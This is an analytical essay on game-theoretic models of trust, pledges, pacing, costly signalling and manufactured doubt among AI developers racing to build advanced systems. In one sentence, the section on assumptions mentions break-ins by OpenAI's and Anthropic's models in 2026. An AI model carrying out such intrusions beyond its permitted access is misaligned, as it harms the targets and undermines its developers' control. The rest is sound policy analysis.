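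The thresholds rise sharply as the danger falls. If the hazard in the example drops from 1 to 0.6, they rise from 19% and 47% to 64% and 90%, because a firm gains less from a joint stop and loses more by stopping alone. Greater patience lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate their zones with a discount rate of 10%, which gives thresholds of about 9% and 17%, although this rate is lower than one of their assumptions allows. Modest distrust therefore does the most damage when a technology is only just dangerous enough for both firms to want a joint stop.

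Faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms to stop. It makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival follows sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by carrying on until it has proof that the rival has stopped. Suppose trust in the example is 20%. If news takes two periods on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes one period, the threshold for stopping together rises to 25%, and the firms race for ever in every equilibrium. If it takes 0.4 periods, the threshold for stopping first falls below 20%, which puts the firms in the high zone. Even with instant news, neither firm would ever stop if trust were below 11%.

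### When firms know each other and may still race

Firms can end up racing even when they have no doubt about each other's type. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), each firm knows the other's preferences and sees its progress. Each can choose any speed from a full stop to a full-speed race, and can restart after pausing. Safety research advances steadily at a speed that neither firm controls. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. Firms that are level with safety research can stay out of danger by advancing at the same speed as the research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

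In one example, a firm that develops at full speed makes its own profit grow at a rate of 2 and its rival's shrink at a rate of 1. Safety research moves at half of full speed. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both slow down. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's growth by 0.5, which is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard above 0.5. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that always races, loses 1.0 in growth, so the hazard would have to be above 1.0.

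Since the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard does for firms that start level with safety research. They mostly study equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race, not its history. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is one of these equilibria, and two level firms do not pace for ever in any of them. Between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

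At an effective hazard of 0.9, each of two level firms gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race (again in multiples of current profit). Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh explain why using the example of a firm that has a small lead and has just drawn level with safety research. If it keeps racing, it gets 0.3448. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. The loss is only 1.5% of the firm's value, but it is enough to make the firm race.

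If the rival would instead join the leader in pacing after catching up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formulas. A leader unsure what the rival would do would need only about a 17% chance of it joining for the slowdown to be worthwhile. As in the assurance game, the race continues because each firm expects it to, and a modest change in expectations could end it.

Pacing becomes more attractive if the hazard rises, safety research speeds up or firms become more patient. Whether firms pace also depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader near the safety threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up. But if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety research, the leader races for ever even in that equilibrium, because it would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting for safety research to catch up. A pledge to pace could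 therefore come too late, even between firms that know each other well.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

In Fudenberg and Koh's variant with hidden capabilities, there is a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it, and only released models earn profits or create risk. A firm that has promised to pace its development can race in secret during the lag. Its rival starts racing too when it discovers this, but by then the firm that broke its promise has a permanent lead.

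With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 periods. At that lag, a firm that cheats gains a lead that makes its profit about 36% higher than it would be with a level rival. The extra profit lasts until disaster strikes, and the prospect of earning it exactly offsets the risk of the race that follows. The longest lag at which pacing can last depends on the hazard as follows.

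| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing (periods) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

Firms can tolerate a longer lag in discovering a breach when a race is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats can expect less time to enjoy its lead. The model does not fix the length of a period, but at a hazard of 0.9, a race leads to disaster after 1.1 periods on average, and the longest tolerable lag is just over half of that. If firms thought a race would take ten years on average to cause a disaster, they could therefore tolerate a lag of about five years, but if they thought it would take one year, they would have to discover a breach within about six months.

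Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could shorten or remove the lag.

Faster discovery never makes pacing harder in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it can prevent a joint stop. A firm that expects to hear when its rival stops has a reason to keep racing until then, but a firm gains less from cheating if its rival would soon find out. Monitoring that quickly exposes breaches should therefore support a pledge more reliably than monitoring that only confirms when a company has stopped.

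### When knowing more raises the risk

A firm may trust its rival's intentions and still be unsure of the rival's capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this kind of doubt between two states, but the reasoning carries over to firms. Each player has a randomly drawn capability and decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. More safety makes a player less likely to win, but also makes its technology less likely to cause a disaster if it does win. A disaster leaves both players with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that succeeds safely is worth less, with the difference between these two payoffs called enmity.

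The race also has a level of decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead determines the winner. At a decisiveness of 6, a player with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a player with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more, and cutting corners on safety gains a player little. Greater decisiveness therefore usually makes the race more dangerous.

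If both players' capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. A player far ahead can be careful and still stay ahead, but when the two are close, each cuts back on safety to get in front. In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, and with enmity at 0.9, a leader whose capability is 0.9 above its rival's takes no risk. With a lead of 0.45, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 0.09, a 90% chance.

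If each player knows only its own capability, strong players take more care because they expect to win, and weak players take more risks. In a highly decisive race, the danger then comes mainly from cases in which both players are weak. Making capabilities public removes some of this danger, but it adds danger when the players learn that they are closely matched.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information makes the race riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6. The effect also depends on how widely capabilities vary. When any lead decides the race, their formulas imply that making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 37% to 42% if capabilities range from 0 to 1.8, but lowers it from 65% to 63% if they range from 0 to 1. Two weak players seldom meet when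 the range is wider, so there is less for public information to improve.

Players that do not know their own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them, so they are at least as safe as players that know only their own capability. Real developers know too much about their own models for such ignorance to be a realistic option.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was in a close race and hurried to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. In the missile race of the same period, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases do not test the model, since the researchers chose them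 as illustrations and acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to measure.

They expect decisiveness to be higher when researchers know what they need to do and can predict their progress. If that becomes true of AI as developers approach a breakthrough, publishing capabilities could calm the race at first and make it more dangerous later. A developer that wants to reassure its rivals would then have to be careful about what it reveals. Evidence that it is keeping its pledge might help, but if it also reveals that it is only slightly behind, the leader might cut its safety work.

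### What each model means by distrust

Distrust in *Racing to Ruin* is doubt about a rival's character. A firm could reduce that doubt only by showing that it is willing to stop, and publishing its capability test results would not show this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm knows its rival's character but may expect it to race, or fear that it has been racing in secret. A joint announcement might change that expectation, but only inspection would settle whether the rival has been racing in secret. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, all competitors want to win and know this about each other, so honesty about intentions would change nothing.

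An observer who sees only that a firm has weakened its safeguards cannot tell which kind of distrust caused the change, or whether distrust caused it at all. If Anthropic believed that a rival was secretly close to a breakthrough, for example, it might relax its own safeguards without thinking the rival dishonest or reckless.

### How far the assumptions hold

All three models have two players, but at least nine companies develop advanced AI models. Fudenberg and Koh explain that their upper limit under complete trust extends to any number of firms, since each can count on the others to stop in turn. But trust is harder to establish among more firms, as the earlier examples with five developers showed. With four rivals and the same payoffs, a firm would have to be about 83% sure of each rival to have the 47% trust in all four that it needs to stop first. The problem is worse if some rivals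 are in other countries, because verifying a pause may then require agreements between states.

The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers care only about profit, and a disaster costs them only their future earnings. If they also considered the harm to everyone else, they would find it easier to keep to a joint pace. But the danger in these models depends on how advanced the leading system is, not on who built it. This leaves out one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, which was that less responsible developers might take the lead. A firm that considers itself safer than its rivals has a reason other than profit to race, and several firms could each believe they are the safer one.

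The problem of trust in *Racing to Ruin* arises only because an accident at either firm ruins both. If an accident ruined only the firm that caused it, the firm in the earlier example would stop whatever its rival did, because its own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, while the hazard it would escape by stopping is 1. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 were closer to this case, since the legal and reputational risks fell mainly on the company responsible. This may help explain why each company paused some of its work without waiting for the other, and it is a reason not to expect the same response to a danger that all the companies share.

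In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping development removes all further risk. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if a technology remained dangerous after both firms had stopped, the growth of the risk, not its level, would restrain them. A severe but constant danger could not end the race, because a firm would face it whether or not it stopped. Firms already facing a high risk would also have less future profit to protect, so they would care less about adding to the risk.

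Finally, the firms in both papers know the hazard exactly, and being cautious doesn't help them learn how to reduce it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* instead models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind holds off on using the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, even though it would like to win.

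Disagreement about the hazard could undo a joint slowdown more easily than any of these models implies. With the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, a firm that estimates the effective hazard at 0.4 would prefer both firms racing to both pacing. A firm that estimates it at 0.9 would pace if it expected its rival to do the same, and one that estimates it at 1.1 would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced. The highest estimate is less than three times the lowest, and developers probably cannot measure a hazard this precisely, since Anthropic could not tell from its tests of biological knowledge whether the risk from its models was high or low.

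## How can a developer show that its pledge is sincere?

A developer that wants its rivals to believe its pledge has to do something that an insincere developer would not copy. The usual test for such an act comes from the hiring model in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer cannot tell in advance which workers will produce 2 and which will produce 1. Education adds nothing to output here, but the more productive workers find it easier. Reaching education level y costs them y/2 and costs the others y.

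Suppose the employer pays 2 to workers who have reached a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level then raises a worker's pay by 1. Less able workers won't get the education if the required level is above 1, and able workers will if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief that education shows ability turns out to be correct.

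A developer can show that its pledge is sincere by doing something that is worthwhile for a sincere developer but not for an opportunist, which wants its rivals' trust so that it can break its word at a better moment. Even a large sacrifice doesn't prove sincerity if an opportunist would make it too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) compares two signals that animals send to predators. A gazelle's high leaps are hard for a slow gazelle to fake, whereas harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones.

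A signal that works can still leave everyone worse off. If three-quarters of the workers in Spence's example are able, an employer that could not tell which ones were able would pay every worker 1.75. With signalling, able workers keep less than 1.5 after the cost of their education, and the others get 1. If most developers are sincere, proving it could likewise leave them worse off than the doubt does.

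### How large a penalty has to be

A developer could show that its pledge is sincere by accepting a penalty for breaking it. Suppose an opportunist that has won its rivals' trust gains 8 more by breaking its pledge than by keeping it, and the rivals detect a breach with a probability of 0.4. A penalty of P reduces the opportunist's expected gain by 0.4P, so P must be at least 8/0.4, or 20, to offset the gain. If an approaching breakthrough raises the gain to 80, the penalty must be at least 200.

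If inspectors never wrongly found a breach, a sincere developer would never pay a penalty of any size. But suppose they wrongly find one in 5% of cases. If breaking the pledge raises the risk of a penalty only from 5% to 40%, the penalty has to rise to about 229 to offset a prize of 80. A sincere developer can then expect to lose about 11 to mistaken findings, so it won't sign if its rivals' trust is worth only 5 to it. If inspectors caught 90% of breaches, a penalty of about 94 would be enough, and the sincere developer would sign because its expected loss would fall to 4.7.

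The deterrent effect of penalties is also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company is worth 150, a fine of 200 deters it no more than a fine of 150 would.

A penalty large enough to deter breaches may still not reveal which developers are sincere. The appendices of *Demonstrating Restraint* model this with a state that expects a decisive advantage from AI and a rival that may attack first to prevent it. In the equivalent case for developers, the rival decides whether to race now or trust the other's pledge. Suppose either type of developer loses 5 if its rival races, and an opportunist can gain 8 by betraying a rival that trusts it. If every breach comes to light, a penalty of 8 deters both types from breaking the pledge. But an opportunist agrees to the penalty as readily as a sincere developer does, because refusing it would make the rival race. The outcome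 is pooling, in which both types sign and rivals can rely on their pledges but can't tell which signatories are sincere.

An opportunist refuses to sign only if two conditions hold. Keeping the pledge must reduce its payoff by at least 5, so that it would rather face a racing rival than keep the pledge, and the penalty for cheating must be at least 13, so that signing and cheating is no better than refusing. For most purposes, rivals don't need these conditions to hold, because the smaller penalty already makes both types keep the pledge.

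### Four ways to pay for trust

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, and they sink costs by incurring them at the start, whatever happens afterwards. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that the two kinds differ both in when the signaller incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaller does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal, shown here with examples for an AI developer.

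| | Cost is the same whether or not the developer keeps its pledge | Cost depends on whether it keeps its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid at the start** | Sunk costs: building a laboratory to test models for danger | Reducible costs: leaving a deposit that comes back if the developer keeps its word |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs: funding outside audits every year | Tying hands: signing a contract with a penalty for a breach |

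Many real acts mix these kinds. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base to show it will defend an ally. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. A testing laboratory would involve both kinds of cost too. Installments can also create a new problem of trust, because a developer that promises to pay for ten years of audits may stop after two. To make the promise believable, the developer would need to face a penalty for stopping.

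*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of signal to AI. Its examples include public promises to test models (tying hands), large testing facilities (sunk costs) and accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres (installment costs). It counts investment in models that are easier to interpret as a reducible cost. A deposit returned only if the developer keeps its pledge is a clearer example, since an interpretable model might recoup its cost through easier maintenance even if the developer broke the pledge.

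Quek tested all four kinds of signal in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. All four kinds made the threat more credible at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did so at a cost of 2. These results are only a rough guide to how a rival's executives would judge a deposit, because the experiments concerned threats rather than promises of restraint and the participants had nothing at stake.

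*Demonstrating Restraint* is much more pessimistic about sunk and installment costs. With the numbers used above, a sincere developer would pay up to 5 to stop its rival from racing. An opportunist would pay up to 13, because it also expects to gain 8 from betrayal. Any payment large enough to deter the opportunist would therefore also deter the sincere developer. In Spence's example, by contrast, both groups gain the same from education, but it costs the more able group less.

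Such spending can still distinguish a sincere developer from an opportunist if the sincere one values what the money buys. Suppose a safety research programme costs 15, and a sincere developer considers the results worth 11. Its net cost is 4, which is less than the 5 it gains from trust. An opportunist that sees no value in the results would bear the full cost of 15, so it declines. But if the research also made products more reliable, and this was worth 11 to the opportunist, both would pay for it. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this point about research on getting models to follow their written specifications. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so funding it is weak evidence of restraint.

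### Prizes that grow and leaders who change

A penalty must still deter the developer in the future, when the developer may be much more powerful than when it signed. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. States usually punish one another through later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care about those. Sums that look enormous today could also seem trivial after rapid growth driven by AI. A penalty of 20 is enough to deter a developer when the prize for breaking the pledge is 8, but not once the prize has grown to 80.

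A deposit avoids some of this, because the other side already holds it. The paper suggests that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Leaving the chips there indefinitely would also remove the temptation to wait for their return and then cheat. To keep up with a growing prize, the deposit could increase over time or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as valuable historical artefacts. A company could also deposit its own shares, which would probably rise in value as the prize did, although a breach that made the company dominant might raise their value further.

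The type shift problem is that whoever sends a signal may no longer be in charge, or may have changed their mind, when the time comes to honour it. *Demonstrating Restraint* models this as a probability p that a restrained state turns aggressive. Its rival still holds back only if p is no higher than the loss from acting now divided by the loss from a later betrayal. If a developer would lose 2 by racing now and 10 by being betrayed, it can accept up to a 20% chance that its rival changes. Suppose a sincere developer has a 10% chance of becoming an opportunist each year. The chance that it has changed is 19% after two years and 27% after three, so a convincing signal sent today reassures the rival for only two years.

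A change of leadership weakens signals of character more than it weakens penalties. A penalty large enough to restrain an opportunist would also restrain new leaders, unless they valued the gains from breaking the pledge more than anyone had expected. Signals of character therefore need to be repeated. *Demonstrating Restraint* recommends continuous diplomacy partly for this reason, and regular audits could serve the same purpose for a company.

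The players in *Demonstrating Restraint* are states, and no court can enforce agreements between rival states. AI companies in the same country can sign contracts that a court will enforce. A company that gained a decisive lead would also still be subject to its government, at least at first, so the shift in power would be less complete than if a state had gained it. But a company's character may change faster than a state's, since a board can replace a chief executive in a day and a buyer can replace the board. Foreign rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. According to the paper, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as evidence of American state power. A company's pledge might therefore reassure a domestic competitor but not a foreign one.

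### Small steps that carry a risk

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose model of arms races appeared earlier, argued in work published in 2000 and 2005 that two rivals can build trust by taking risks in stages, instead of one having to prove itself before the other will trust it. One side makes a concession small enough that a sincere player could risk having it exploited, but large enough that an opportunist would not make it just to set up a later betrayal. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's arms reductions and withdrawal from Afghanistan went further than Western governments expected of an expansionist power.

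The payoff tables from the beginning can show how large a step has to be. Suppose two developers face a pause in two stages, with the stakes divided between the stages. Conditional developers have the payoffs of the assurance game, and opportunists have those of the prisoner's dilemma. Conditional developers pause in the first stage, and pause in the second only if both developers paused in the first. Each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is conditional.

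If the first stage carries only 10% of the stakes, an opportunist gets 3.35 by pausing first and racing later, compared with 2.15 by racing from the start. It therefore pauses, as a conditional developer would, so pausing doesn't distinguish the two. If the first stage carries 60%, the opportunist gets 2.6 by pausing and 2.9 by racing, so it races. A conditional developer gets 2.4 by pausing and 2.3 by racing, so it still pauses, and the two can be told apart. At 80%, pausing is too risky even for the conditional developer. The range of first-stage stakes that separates the two depends on how much trust there is at the start.

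| Initial trust in the rival | Smallest first step that works (share of the stakes) | Largest first step that works |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None |
| 40% | 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 56% | 86% |

In a single stage, a conditional developer needs 67% trust before it will pause. Two stages reduce this to about 29%. Stages can therefore greatly help developers that are suspicious of each other, but they still require some initial trust. Rosenstock makes a similar point about models in which players apologise for past defections. In those models, cooperation cannot begin unless a player is willing to risk exploitation.

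A prize that grows over time also makes sincerity harder to show. At 50% trust, if an opportunist could get more than 8 instead of 5 by racing alone in the second stage, no first step would prove a developer sincere, because the opportunist would make any sacrifice that a conditional developer would find worthwhile. When Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators and OpenAI promised to match it, the companies followed the pattern that Kydd describes, with one side moving first and the other responding. But neither risked much if the other failed to follow, so an opportunist could have made the same promise.

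### When silence gives a developer away

Developers might also show that their pledges are sincere by publishing evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that competition can force everyone to disclose, even without a law. Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100 that it can prove, and all scores are equally common. If nobody published, outsiders would assume an average of 50, so every developer with a higher score would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until outsiders assume that any silent developer has the worst possible score, and only a developer with that score is content to stay silent.

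The argument holds only if publishing is a small burden. If the burden is equivalent to losing 10 points, developers that score below 20 stay silent. One that scores exactly 20 would be left with 10 after publishing, which is also the average score of those that stay silent. If the burden is equivalent to losing 30 points, every developer below 60 stays silent.

It also needs outsiders to know that the evidence exists. Suppose half of all developers have never run the test. Developers will then often be silent because they have no score to report, and any developer with a score below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. If nobody can check the scores, every developer can claim 100, and outsiders have no reason to believe the claims.

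All of these difficulties affect AI companies' disclosures. CSET notes that transparency can conflict with security, which is one reason people can infer little from a company's silence about how it protects its model weights.

A company can also mislead without saying anything false. Rosenstock describes firms that advertise a product's good result on one measure and leave out poor results on related ones. A developer that ran 20 tests could publish only the five best results. Readers can draw the right conclusion from the missing 15 only if they know the developer ran them. Publishing everything may not help, since readers may be unable to find the results that matter.

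### What would each act cost an insincere developer?

Publishing a safety framework is almost as easy for an opportunist as for anyone else. Rosenstock points out that a company's ethical principles can be sincerely written and still be useless for predicting what the company will do. However, a company that later breaks a voluntary commitment may look hypocritical to employees and regulators, face claims of deceptive advertising or, if it is publicly traded, be liable for misleading shareholders, according to a reader's comment on a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Teams and procedures set up to carry out the promise can also be hard to dismantle.

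The comment draws on experience in other industries and gives no examples of companies that suffered these consequences. The consequences also fall mainly on a company that breaks a promise that is still in force. An opportunist can avoid them by rewriting the promise first or using an escape clause. Anthropic's grade from the Future of Life Institute did not fall after the company dropped its promise to pause, so revising a promise can do little damage to a developer's reputation.

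Risk reports like those Anthropic now publishes put more pressure on an insincere developer, because it must either admit a danger or conceal it. But concealment is risky only if someone can discover it, and a developer that writes its own report, chooses the tests and controls access to the model may not expect to be caught. It may not need to lie either, since it can admit a serious risk and still defend the release.

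Embedded evaluators would take up some of a sincere developer's staff time and add a risk of leaks. An opportunist would also lose its chance to cheat in secret, so accepting evaluators is a better test of sincerity than publishing a framework or a report. In the penalty example, raising the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts the penalty needed to deter a breach from 20 to about 9. These benefits depend on what the evaluators can see and whom they can tell. An opportunist has little to fear if it chooses which projects they see and can stop them from publishing. If it can remove them at will, their removal at least warns rivals, provided that the rivals hear of it.

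A delayed release sacrifices revenue. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare before others had similar systems. An opportunistic developer might also have accepted the lost sales, either because it feared lawsuits or because it could use the model in its own laboratories to build the next one. A developer that withholds a product can still race its rivals, so the delay is better evidence of caution about customers' use of a model than of willingness to let a rival overtake.

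A corporate structure is a stronger signal of sincerity the more power the founders and investors actually give up. If independent trustees can replace directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to let them do, an opportunist risks losing control of the company when it tries to break its pledge, while a sincere developer risks this only if it disagrees with the trustees. Such a structure can also outlast a chief executive, which helps with the type shift problem. But an opportunist gives up almost nothing by adopting it if investors can abolish it, or if the trustees depend on managers for all their information.

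### Safety as marketing

These estimates all leave out what a developer gains from looking safe. Safety can attract customers, staff and investors, so conduct that seems like a sacrifice may benefit the developer overall. According to an analysis by Fudan University, Amodei's account of Anthropic's support for transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois presents the company's policy work, and its head start in complying, to investors as an advantage. A company can both believe in a law and benefit from it, and outsiders cannot tell from its support which motive matters more.

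In Spence's terms, the publicity reduces the net cost of the act. If a programme costs 15 but brings in 11 of extra sales, its net cost to any developer is only 4, and it no longer distinguishes a sincere developer from an opportunist. Rewards for visible safety can also make a signal less informative over time. Rosenstock compares this to a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. If customers and outside graders reward detailed frameworks, companies have a reason to write them even if they don't intend to follow them.

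Safety measures that attract customers are still useful. If customers insist on thorough testing, rivals can rely on a developer to do it for as long as that demand lasts. But the incentive is weakest for a promise to pause, because customers who value a reliable product may not want to wait a year for a better one. The incentive could also reverse if a rival released a much more capable model. A developer would need to restrain itself where customers would not notice to show that it wanted more than good publicity, for instance by leaving a powerful model unused in its own laboratories. Rivals would not notice this restraint either, unless evaluators inside the company could confirm it.

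## Can doubt be created on purpose?

A developer that struggles to prove its sincerity will also struggle to refute a false claim that it is insincere. In the cascade described earlier, such a claim can lead developers to drop their pledges even though their goals haven't changed.

Suppose again that the cost of dropping a pledge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and that getting ahead of a rival is worth 1. Exposure is now 8. A developer that expects a share p of rivals to drop their pledges will drop its own if its cost is below 1 + 7p. The cascade stops when 33% of developers have dropped their pledges.

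Now a false rumour convinces everyone that a further 10% of rivals will drop their pledges regardless of cost. Each developer at first expects 40% to drop (the 10%, plus a third of the other 90%), which raises the cut-off from 3.3 to 3.8. But each also knows that its rivals have heard the rumour and are more likely to drop as a result, so expectations and the cut-off keep rising until developers expect 51% to drop. The cut-off is then 4.6, so 46% actually drop. The chance that two developers both keep their pledges falls from 44% to 29%.

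If the rumour had been true, 51% would have dropped their pledges. Anyone who counted the withdrawals afterwards would probably conclude that it was true, since 46% is much closer to 51% than to 33%, and nobody could detect the difference between 46% and 51% among a handful of leading companies. The developers don't have to believe the rumour. If each dismisses it but thinks that its rival believes it, 42% drop their pledges. The effect is weaker at lower exposure. At an exposure of 6, the same rumour raises the share that drops only from 20% to 27%.

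### A provocation that deceives nobody

A third party can also end cooperation without misleading anyone, according to *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012), which adds an "extremist" to the arms race between two countries. In a version for AI companies, the extremist could be an investor in developer A that wants A to race and developer B to hold back. Everyone knows what the investor wants. Unlike B, the investor also knows how much A would lose by dropping its pledge. It can only speak in public, for example by calling B's pledge a sham.

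If A is certain to drop its pledge or certain to keep it, the attack can only make B more likely to drop, which the investor doesn't want. The investor therefore attacks only when A is wavering, that is, when A would keep its pledge in calm conditions but drop it if B seemed likely to drop. B understands this and takes the attack as a sign that A is about to drop, so B drops its own pledge unless it is a committed type. A expects B to react this way and drops too, even if neither of them believes what the investor said about B.

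With an exposure of 8 and the other numbers as before, the paper's equations give the following outcomes.

| A's cost of dropping | What the investor does | What A does | Chance that B drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5 | Stays silent | Drops | 50% |
| 4.5 to 6.6 | Attacks B's pledge | Drops | 80% |
| Above 6.6 | Stays silent | Keeps | 50% |

Without the investor, each developer would drop its pledge 33% of the time, and the chance that both keep their pledges would be 44%. With the investor, that chance falls to 17%. Even the investor's silence does harm, because B infers from it that A is not one of the wavering types, all of which would have kept their pledges. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the investor leaves every type of A and B worse off, including the types of A that want to race, because their rival is more likely to race.

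A and B could do better by agreeing to ignore the investor. But each would have reason to urge restraint on the other even if it planned to race itself, so neither could rely on the other's appeal. Leaders may also look weak if they do not respond to a provocation. Baliga and Sjöström show that ignoring it is always one of the equilibria when responding brings a leader no popularity, but may not be when responding brings enough.

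The investor can influence the developers only if racing is a strategic complement, meaning that each developer is more inclined to race if its rival does. If racing were a strategic substitute, provoking B would make A more cautious, so the investor would always stay silent and nobody would learn anything from its silence. A "pacifist" that wants A to hold back could then succeed by staging a peace rally. The rally would signal that A will back down, which would encourage B to race and so make A hold back. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed that the West disarm alone. With the payoffs used earlier for substitutes, the pacifist would have this opportunity in only about 1% of cases. With complements, a pacifist has no influence, because it would send the calming message whatever it knew.

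Most people who comment on AI companies know much less than this investor. Someone who attacks B's pledge without knowing A's cost may lead B to drop its pledge while A keeps its own. Baliga and Sjöström find that such a gamble is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high. They also find well-informed provocations mildly reassuring, because a provocateur would not bother with one if its own side's leaders were already determined to fight. A public attack by a well-informed investor in A would similarly suggest that A's leaders had not yet decided to race.

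### Doubt that protects

A player can also create doubt about itself. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons and a large power that may attack it. The small power can admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuse them. A hawkish large power always attacks and a dovish one never does, but an opportunist attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. An unarmed small power can therefore deter an opportunist by refusing inspections, which is called "deterrence by doubt". The paper's main example is Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt about them because he thought that removing it would encourage his enemies to attack.

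Such doubt can reduce the number of weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small power loses 20 in an attack if it is unarmed and 10 if it is armed. The large power has a 20% chance of being a hawk and a 40% chance of being an opportunist. A weapons programme costs 2.5 and has a 50% chance of success. If inspectors reveal the result, success reduces the chance of attack from 60% to 20% and the expected loss from 12 to 2. The programme therefore saves 5 on average, twice its cost, so the small power always goes ahead. If nobody can see the result, weapons reduce the damage from an attack but don't make one less likely. The programme is then worth its cost only if the chance of an attack is above 50%, so the small power may arm only some of the time. However, some opportunists will mistakenly attack when the small power is armed.

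An armed country may hide its weapons too. The large power fears that a few small powers are reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, and it may take openness as a sign of recklessness. So the pressure that forces everyone to disclose in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument can fail here.

Similarly, a developer that is far behind might hide its position so that a leader tempted to race would fear a quick response. Refusing to admit evaluators therefore does not prove that a developer is cheating. But in the assurance game, the same secrecy can end cooperation, because a rival that will pause only if the other developer does needs to be confident that the other is pausing.

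Baliga and Sjöström also describe an equilibrium in which only opportunists demand inspections, because only they would act on the result. Hawks and doves both send conciliatory messages. If this carried over to AI, a company demanding proof of a rival's progress might be the one most ready to exploit what it learned.

A player may also be vague because its audiences want different things. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a country facing one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack it if it were becoming strong, so the country may prefer to reveal nothing. An AI company that wants investors to expect it to race and regulators to expect it to pause has a similar reason to word its pledge vaguely.

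### Who could gain from doubt about AI pledges?

A developer that wants to abandon its pledge gains an excuse if people come to doubt its rivals' sincerity, especially if the pledge has an escape clause. A company that is behind and part of a joint pause may gain if doubt ends the pause, which would have kept it behind. If it is outside the pause, however, it is better off when the leaders keep trusting each other and stay paused.

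Opponents of regulation can use doubt to argue that safety laws are a trick by the companies that support them. Supporters of regulation can use it too, because the case for a law is stronger if nobody can rely on voluntary promises. A government that wants its own companies to race and foreign ones to hold back has the same preferences as the extremist in the 2012 model.

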